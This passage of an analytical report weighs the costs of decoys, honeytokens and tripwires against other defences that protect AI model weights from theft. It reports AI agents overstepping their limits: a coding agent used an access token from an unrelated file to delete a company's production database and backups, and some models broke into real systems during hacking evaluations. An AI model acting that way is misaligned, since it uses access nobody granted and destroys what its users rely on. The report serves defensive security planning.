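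Docker's *Coding Agent Horror Stories* explains how an agent can come across a credential during routine work. When somebody asks it to connect a program to an online service, it reads the project's settings file to find the key's name. The key's value then enters the model's context, and the agent may copy it into another file. If the key is a decoy, the copy can later raise an alert from a location where the security team never planted it, and the team will start investigating in the wrong place.

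Some contacts with decoys would reveal a real problem. GitGuardian's *AI Agents Security for Developers* describes an agent, Cursor running Claude Opus 4.6, that tried to fix a credential mismatch at the software company PocketOS in April 2026. The agent found an access token in an unrelated file and used it to delete the company's production database and backups in nine seconds. If that token had been a decoy, the agent would have deleted nothing, and the company would have learned that its agent used credentials nobody had given it for the task.

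That alert would be a finding rather than a false alarm. An agent that only reads a settings file in its own project has usually done nothing wrong, so the developer could log reads without alerting anyone and raise an urgent alert when an agent tries to use the key. The logged reads are still useful because, as *Honeypots for AI Agents* notes, they show where agents have more access than they need. Removing that access would reduce both the number of alerts and the damage an agent could do.

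An AI developer should not keep its agents away from decoys by telling them which files to avoid, because anyone who could read those instructions, including an intruder who had taken over an agent, would have a list of the decoys.

An hour per alert may not be enough to tell a misbehaving agent from an intruder. Elastic, a security company, investigated a developer's Mac in July 2026 after two separate searches led to it on the same day. The machine had been producing alerts for three days. Most were noise from networking programs and AI tools, but some were signs that something had sent out credentials and set a program to start automatically. An AI developer has the advantage of detailed records of what its agents did, and can use another model to sort them, but a person still has to decide whether somebody planted the instruction the agent followed.

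### Risks that decoys create

A badly configured honeypot can help an intruder, as the NCSC warned after its trials. Suppose the team leaves an old software flaw in a fake weight server to make it attractive, and connects the server to the research network to make it believable. An intruder who breaks in can then use it to attack real machines on that network. The developer can reduce the risk by blocking connections from the honeypot to real systems and hiring testers to try to break out of it, but both add to the cost.

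A planted key without permissions is safer, but it may gain them later. An administrator might give every service account, including the decoy, permission to read a storage system. The quarterly check should therefore confirm that the key still unlocks nothing and still raises an alert.

A fake checkpoint filled with meaningless numbers might get into real research by accident, because many programs automatically load the newest file in a folder. The resulting model would produce nonsense, so researchers would usually notice quickly, but they might spend a day looking for a bug that doesn't exist. At $2 per chip-hour, a wasted day on 1,000 chips would cost $48,000. A damaged copy of a real model would fool a thief for longer, but it would also be more dangerous to the developer's own research, because its poor results could look plausible.

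Researchers shouldn't have to guess which of their files are real. A developer can protect them by letting jobs load only checkpoints from an approved list, but it has to restrict access to the list, because an intruder who can read it can tell which checkpoints are fake. A developer that can't enforce the list would do better to plant fake keys than fake weights.

Keeping the decoys' locations secret also causes problems. If only two people know where the decoys are, both may be asleep when an alert arrives, and the company may lose track of the decoys if both leave. The on-call engineer needs a way to look up a single decoy without seeing the full list, and the system should record each lookup.

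Secrecy can also strain trust among staff. Employees who learn about the decoys only when security questions them may feel that the company set out to trap them, particularly if the bait was something like a file of salaries or planned dismissals, which would mostly catch curious colleagues. The company can tell everyone that it uses decoys and that accidental contact is not misconduct, without revealing the locations. This may make an insider warier of planted passwords, but the announcement is probably still worthwhile because a research company depends on people sharing information and reporting their own mistakes.

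### Whether tripwires need almost no upkeep

Vendors would dispute much of this. Thinkst advertises "just 3 minutes of setup; no ongoing overhead; nearly 0 false positives". It says few companies run honeypots on internal networks because nobody wants another machine to administer, and its products are meant to remove that work.

The claim is fair for a few honeytokens in rarely accessed places. A cloud key in an administrator's old settings file can sit there for years, and a vendor can maintain the service that sends the alert. If no scanner tests the key and no agent can read the file, the key might take less than an hour of work a year. Even a developer short of security staff can maintain ten of these.

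Decoys are harder to keep working in a research network that changes every week. Engineers replace machines, rebuild software from clean copies and move storage, and any of these can remove a decoy or cut it off from its alert system. Suppose each decoy has a 3% chance of failing in any month. After two years without checks, only 48% would still work on average (0.97²⁴), so a team with 20 decoys would have lost about ten without any warning. If the team checked and repaired them every quarter, the expected share still working would never fall below 91%.

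Some decoys also go out of date while they still work. A folder named after an unreleased model looks odd once the company has released that model under another name, and an intruder who notices one stale decoy may start to look for others. Fake checkpoints need the most attention, since staff have to update them when the size and file format of real checkpoints change, and keep researchers' jobs from using them.

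Agents weaken the claim further, because if they set off 110 alerts a year, the yearly work for 20 tripwires rises from 72 hours to 182. That is only about a tenth of one person's time, so the vendors are right that tripwires are cheap. But the developer has to assign those hours to somebody. If it can't, it would be safer with five decoys that somebody tests than with 20 neglected ones.

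## How to decide the size of the share

By the estimates above, a set of 20 tripwires costs about $30,000 in its first year and a programme of 1,000 decoys about $1 million. Both sums look trivial next to the value of a frontier model, but that alone doesn't justify paying for the larger one.

Suppose a foreign state has a 20% chance of attacking in any year, and losing the weights would cost $5 billion. If spending $2 million on decoys cuts the chance that an attack succeeds by 5 percentage points, it prevents an expected loss of $50 million a year (20% × 5% × $5 billion), which is 25 times what the decoys cost.

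But the 20% chance of an attack and the $5 billion loss apply to other defences too. If $2 million of hardening cuts an attack's chance of success by 8 percentage points, it is worth $80 million a year, compared with $50 million for deception. With a loss of $500 million, hardening would be worth $8 million and deception $5 million. With a loss of $50 billion, they would be worth $800 million and $500 million. Hardening is worth 1.6 times as much in each case. A developer choosing between the two can therefore ignore the size of the loss and the chance of an attack, which nobody can estimate well, and ask which use of the next dollar reduces the attacker's chance of success more.

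This shortcut works only if both measures prevent the same losses. If hardening mostly stops criminals and decoys mostly catch spies, the developer has to weigh each measure by the harm those thieves would do. Decoys can also reduce the loss from a theft they fail to prevent, by giving a late warning that protects the next model. If they did this in 10% of attacks and saved $1 billion of the $5 billion each time, that would be worth as much as cutting the attacker's success rate by another two percentage points.

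### The Gordon-Loeb model

The best-known attempt to calculate a security budget comes from two accounting professors at the University of Maryland. Gordon and Loeb (2002), in *The Economics of Information Security Investment*, consider a company deciding how much more to spend on protecting one set of information. They write the net benefit of spending an amount z as:

net benefit = (v − S(z, v)) × L − z

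Here v is the chance that an attack succeeds without the extra spending z, and S(z, v) is the chance that it succeeds with it. L is the loss from a breach multiplied by the chance that somebody attacks. In the model, each extra dollar lowers S by less than the one before. The company should stop spending when the last dollar reduces the expected loss by one dollar.

In one numerical example, an attack would certainly succeed without extra spending, and the loss L from a successful attack is $400,000. The first $100,000 of spending halves the chance of success, which reduces the expected loss by $200,000. Another $100,000 would cut the chance from a half to a third, reducing the expected loss by only about $67,000. The best budget is therefore $100,000, or 25% of the original expected loss.

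Gordon and Loeb proved that, for two broad families of curves, the best budget never exceeds 1/e of the expected loss, or about 37%, and is often much lower. If an attack on the AI developer has a 50% chance of success, the expected loss is 50% × 20% × $5 billion, or $500 million a year, so the ceiling would be about $184 million.

The developer can't use that ceiling to decide how to divide the money, because the model has a single spending variable, z, which covers locks, logs and decoys. A developer could spend $184 million entirely on honeypots, or spend none of it on them, and stay within the ceiling either way.

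The bound is also doubtful for AI developers. Gordon and Loeb say they did not intend the model for national assets or catastrophic losses, and the theft of a frontier AI model could involve both. They also assume that new security measures have no fixed costs, but a half-built secure data centre protects very little. *Investing in Cybersecurity* (2016), a later guide to the model, notes that mathematicians have extended the 37% result to many more curves, but that others have found curves for which it fails. The Maryland researchers still recommend 37% as a general limit. In Maryland Smith Research's *Smith Researchers Produce New Framework for Smarter Cybersecurity Budgeting* (2026), they apply it to attacks that use AI, though they list the effectiveness of security spending among the things companies find hard to measure.

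The idea of diminishing returns is more useful here than the 37% figure. *Investing in Cybersecurity* gives the example of an invented manufacturer that allocates its budget $1 million at a time. For a database worth $100 million with a 60% chance of a breach, the first million saves $45 million, the second about $8 million, the third about $3 million and the fourth $1.35 million. A fifth would save less than it cost. An equally valuable database with an 80% chance of a breach gets only $3 million, because its assumed returns fall faster.

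That example divides money between databases, but the same method works for dividing it between kinds of defence. It also shows why an excellent first purchase doesn't justify a large share. The first 20 tripwires may achieve more per dollar than anything else a developer can buy, while the next 980 decoys may achieve less than a better access control system would for the same money.

### Other uses for the same money

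Decoys compete most directly with other ways to detect an intruder or find a weakness, because these need the same security staff.

Better logs on real assets take priority over decoys if the team could not investigate a decoy alert without them. A planted key may reveal an intruder, but only records of the real systems show whether the intruder also opened the weights. Logs also work better than decoys against an insider or a thief with a forged login. In its *Frontier Safety Roadmap*, Anthropic aims to have central records of all its critical AI development by January 2027, and to use AI to search them for signs of theft or sabotage. Decoys are the better purchase when a team already collects more records than it can read.

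In threat hunting, specialists search the logs for intruders that alerts have missed. At $200 an hour, one full-time hunter costs about $400,000 a year, as much as 13 sets of tripwires. The hunter is more useful against attackers who stay on routers and avoid decoys, as long as those devices keep logs that go back far enough. Decoys are more useful between searches and against intruders whose methods nobody thought to look for.

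Red-team tests can improve every other decision. Suppose a developer can afford either more decoys or stricter controls on contractors' accounts. It expects the decoys to cut an attacker's chance of success by 3 percentage points. The stricter controls would cut it by 5 points if those accounts are a weak route and by 1 if they aren't, and the developer thinks the two equally likely. Either purchase would then cut the chance by 3 points on average. If a test first showed whether the accounts are a weak route, the developer could buy the controls if they are and the decoys if they aren't, for an average cut of 4 points. With the attack chance and loss used above, the extra point is worth $10 million a year, far more than an ordinary test would cost.

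A security test is a better purchase than a decoy when the developer doesn't know which route into its systems is weakest. A second test is worth little if nobody has fixed what the first one found. Commercial testers can't show how well a top-tier state attacker would do. Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* proposes that the National Security Agency, US Cyber Command and the CIA test strategically important AI systems every quarter, using unpublished software flaws, physical break-ins and insiders' credentials.

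An exfiltration test is narrower and cheaper. The team tries to send a harmless file the size of a model out of the network, by every route it can think of, and sees what stops it. An untested boundary contributed to an incident in which Anthropic's models broke into real organisations' systems during hacking evaluations. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), an outside evaluator's test environment had internet access by mistake, and Anthropic had largely relied on that environment's configuration as its only layer of defence. Anthropic now asks evaluators to check that the environment is sealed before every evaluation.

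Those models were not stealing weights, but the same kind of mistake could disable an egress limit without anyone noticing. Decoys would reveal the mistake only if an intruder happened to touch one. A developer that relies on an egress limit should retest it after each major network change before buying more decoys.

### Three developers compared

The best share depends on what a developer has already built. The three cases below use the same 20% chance of attack and $5 billion loss as before, so reducing an attack's chance of success by one percentage point is worth $10 million a year. They use the earlier timing model to estimate how often an alert comes soon enough to stop a theft. All three developers can respond within a day, and their ordinary monitoring takes an average of 176 days to find a spy.

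Intruders whose route contains decoys are assumed to first touch one after an average of 150 days if there are 20 tripwires, and 30 days if there are 1,000 decoys. Nobody has measured these times for top-tier state attackers, and the figures in the next table are also assumptions.

| | Unfinished basic controls | Sound controls, no hardware egress limit | Building towards SL5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks that would succeed if nobody interrupted them | 90% | 50% | 20% |
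| Time from entry to a complete theft | 3 days | 14 days | 214 days |
| Attackers whose route has no decoys | 40% | 40% | 80% |
| Main alternative to decoys | Finish access controls and patching for $5 million, which brings the developer level with the second case | Install a hardware egress limit for $20 million, which lengthens a theft to 214 days | Pay $1 billion for the next stage of secure buildings and hardware, which halves the 20% |

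The results show how many percentage points each purchase takes off an attack's chance of success, with the points per $1 million in brackets.

| | Unfinished basic controls | Sound controls, no hardware egress limit | Building towards SL5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 tripwires ($30,000) | 0.7 (24) | 2.3 (77) | 0.9 (30) |
| Expanding to 1,000 decoys ($970,000 more) | 2.7 (2.8) | 7.5 (7.7) | 0.3 (0.3) |
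| Main alternative | 42.5 (8.5) | 31.5 (1.6) | 3.0 (0.003) |

The developer with unfinished basic controls should buy the tripwires and put the rest of its money into access control and patching. Deception then takes about 0.6% of the new spending. A larger deception programme achieves little because an intruder needs only three days to steal the weights, so most alerts would come too late. Response time matters even more. If the team took three days to act instead of one, neither the tripwires nor the larger programme would stop any thefts, though they might still reveal one afterwards. Before it plants any tripwires, the developer should therefore decide who may cut the connection.

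The case for the larger deception programme is strongest when a developer has sound controls but no hardware egress limit. Intruders then need two weeks, which gives them time to touch a decoy, but nothing slows the final transfer. In the first year, expanding the programme achieves nearly five times as much per dollar as the egress limit, although the limit achieves far more in total. If the developer buys both, deception accounts for about 5% of the $21 million.

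That advantage is partly temporary, because the limit lasts for years while the programme needs money every year. Spread over five years, the limit costs $4 million a year and achieves 7.9 points per $1 million, about the same as expanding the programme. Once the limit is working, the 20 tripwires are worth 6.8 points, because they have 200 more days to catch somebody, and the other 980 decoys add only 2.2. This developer's decision therefore depends mainly on how soon the limit will be in place. A larger programme could fill the gap if the limit is two years away, but if it is three months away, the developer would barely finish placing the decoys in time. A software cap might fill the gap more cheaply, unless the attacker can get around it.

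The result also depends on the assumption that skilled intruders take 30 days on average to touch one of the 1,000 decoys. If they took 60 days, expanding the programme would add 3.1 points instead of 7.5. If they took 150 days, the additional decoys would add nothing.

**Building towards SL5.** The attackers who could still succeed here mostly use insiders, suppliers or tampered hardware, and few of them need to explore the network. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* reports that Anthropic's share prospectus warns that people might seek jobs there under false identities to reach its secrets. If only 40% of attackers avoided the decoys, as in the other cases, both figures for decoys would triple.

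Even the 0.9 points for tripwires may be too high. If all contact with decoys ended after two weeks, the tripwires would be worth only about 0.1 points, while the additional decoys would still be worth about 0.3.

The full deception programme would take about 0.1% of this developer's spending, and the tripwires alone would take 0.003%. Both shares are tiny mainly because the buildings cost so much. A developer that committed a fixed 5% to deception would have to find a use for more than $50 million of decoys.

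The size of the loss affects whether to build for SL5 at all, though it didn't affect the choice between decoys and hardening. Three points are worth $30 million a year, or $300 million over ten years, so the $1 billion stage wouldn't pay for itself. The loss would have to be about $17 billion for it to do so. A company that counts only its own losses might decline to build, while a government that also counts the harm to the public might want it to go ahead. Nevo gives this difference as one of two reasons why AI companies spend too little on security. The other is that a company that spends heavily falls behind rivals that don't.

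### What developers have published about security spending

No AI developer is known to have published what share of its security budget it spends on deception. The clearest public figure on security as a whole comes from Anthropic, which reported in May 2025 that 5.2% of its employees worked in security or closely related roles, just above the bottom of the 5–10% range that its own standard called for. It had added more than 100 security controls, including honeypots, but didn't say how many people worked on the honeypots.

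A developer therefore can't copy the share its rivals spend. The three cases suggest that even if rivals published their shares, the figures would be a poor guide without details of the rivals' other controls.

Estimates of the cost of SL5 are just as rough. Nevo writes that full-scale SL5 facilities would require "tens of billions in funding", but he doesn't break the figure down. It covers data centres that the US government would own and run with private partners, not a single company's upgrades to its own sites. The SL5 Task Force gives no cost in its project description. It wants developers to be able to switch to SL5 within three to six months of deciding to, which would be possible only if they had already paid for much of the building and hardware.

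Anthropic's roadmap says that in May 2026 the company postponed research on extreme security measures, including isolated networks, and moved the resources to a long list of ordinary improvements. It judged that these would make its systems safer sooner, and it doubted that isolated networks would be feasible within a year or two. By October it had built prototypes to measure how much such isolation would slow its work, and it planned to run some models in isolated environments soon. The decision supports finishing basic controls before the most ambitious ones, at least for a company in Anthropic's position, but it didn't involve a choice between controls and decoys.

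### Engineers' time

A large developer may have plenty of money for decoys but too few people to look after them. Anthropic held $131.7 billion in cash at the end of June 2026, according to Mint's *Anthropic warns of ‘catastrophic threat to humanity’*. Its computing and infrastructure costs for the first half of the year were $8.95 billion, according to The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026). At that rate, a $1 million deception programme costs about as much as half an hour of computing and infrastructure.

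People were harder to find. When Anthropic decided in April 2026 that its exposure to attack was growing faster than its defences, it moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy. Some researchers also left model training for security work, and product teams paused most new features. Most teams had met their targets by early summer. Anthropic set its computing clusters to block all outbound traffic by default and cut the number of accounts with standing access to its model weights.

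If the 150 engineers spent ten weeks on this at 40 hours a week, they worked 60,000 hours, which would cost $12 million at $200 an hour. At that price, basic controls would achieve 3.5 points per $1 million in the first case instead of 8.5, only slightly more than a larger deception programme. The $200 rate also excludes the cost of delaying the products those engineers would otherwise have built.

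Counting staff hours instead of dollars can reverse a decision. In the second case, expanding the programme from 20 decoys to 1,000 takes about 4,270 hours in the first year and achieves 1.8 points per 1,000 hours. Much of the egress limit's $20 million goes to equipment and outside contractors. If the limit needs 10,000 hours from the developer's own engineers, it achieves 3.2 points per 1,000 hours. The programme achieved more points per dollar in the first year, but the limit achieves more per staff hour unless it takes more than about 18,000 hours. The tripwires come first on both measures, at about 21 points per 1,000 hours.

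If AI agents set off 5,500 alerts a year, as in the earlier estimate, the larger programme's return would fall to about 0.8 points per 1,000 hours. The developer can easily afford to pay a vendor to run the decoys, which would save some staff time. But when an alert came in, the developer's own engineers would still have to explain what their colleagues and agents had been doing.
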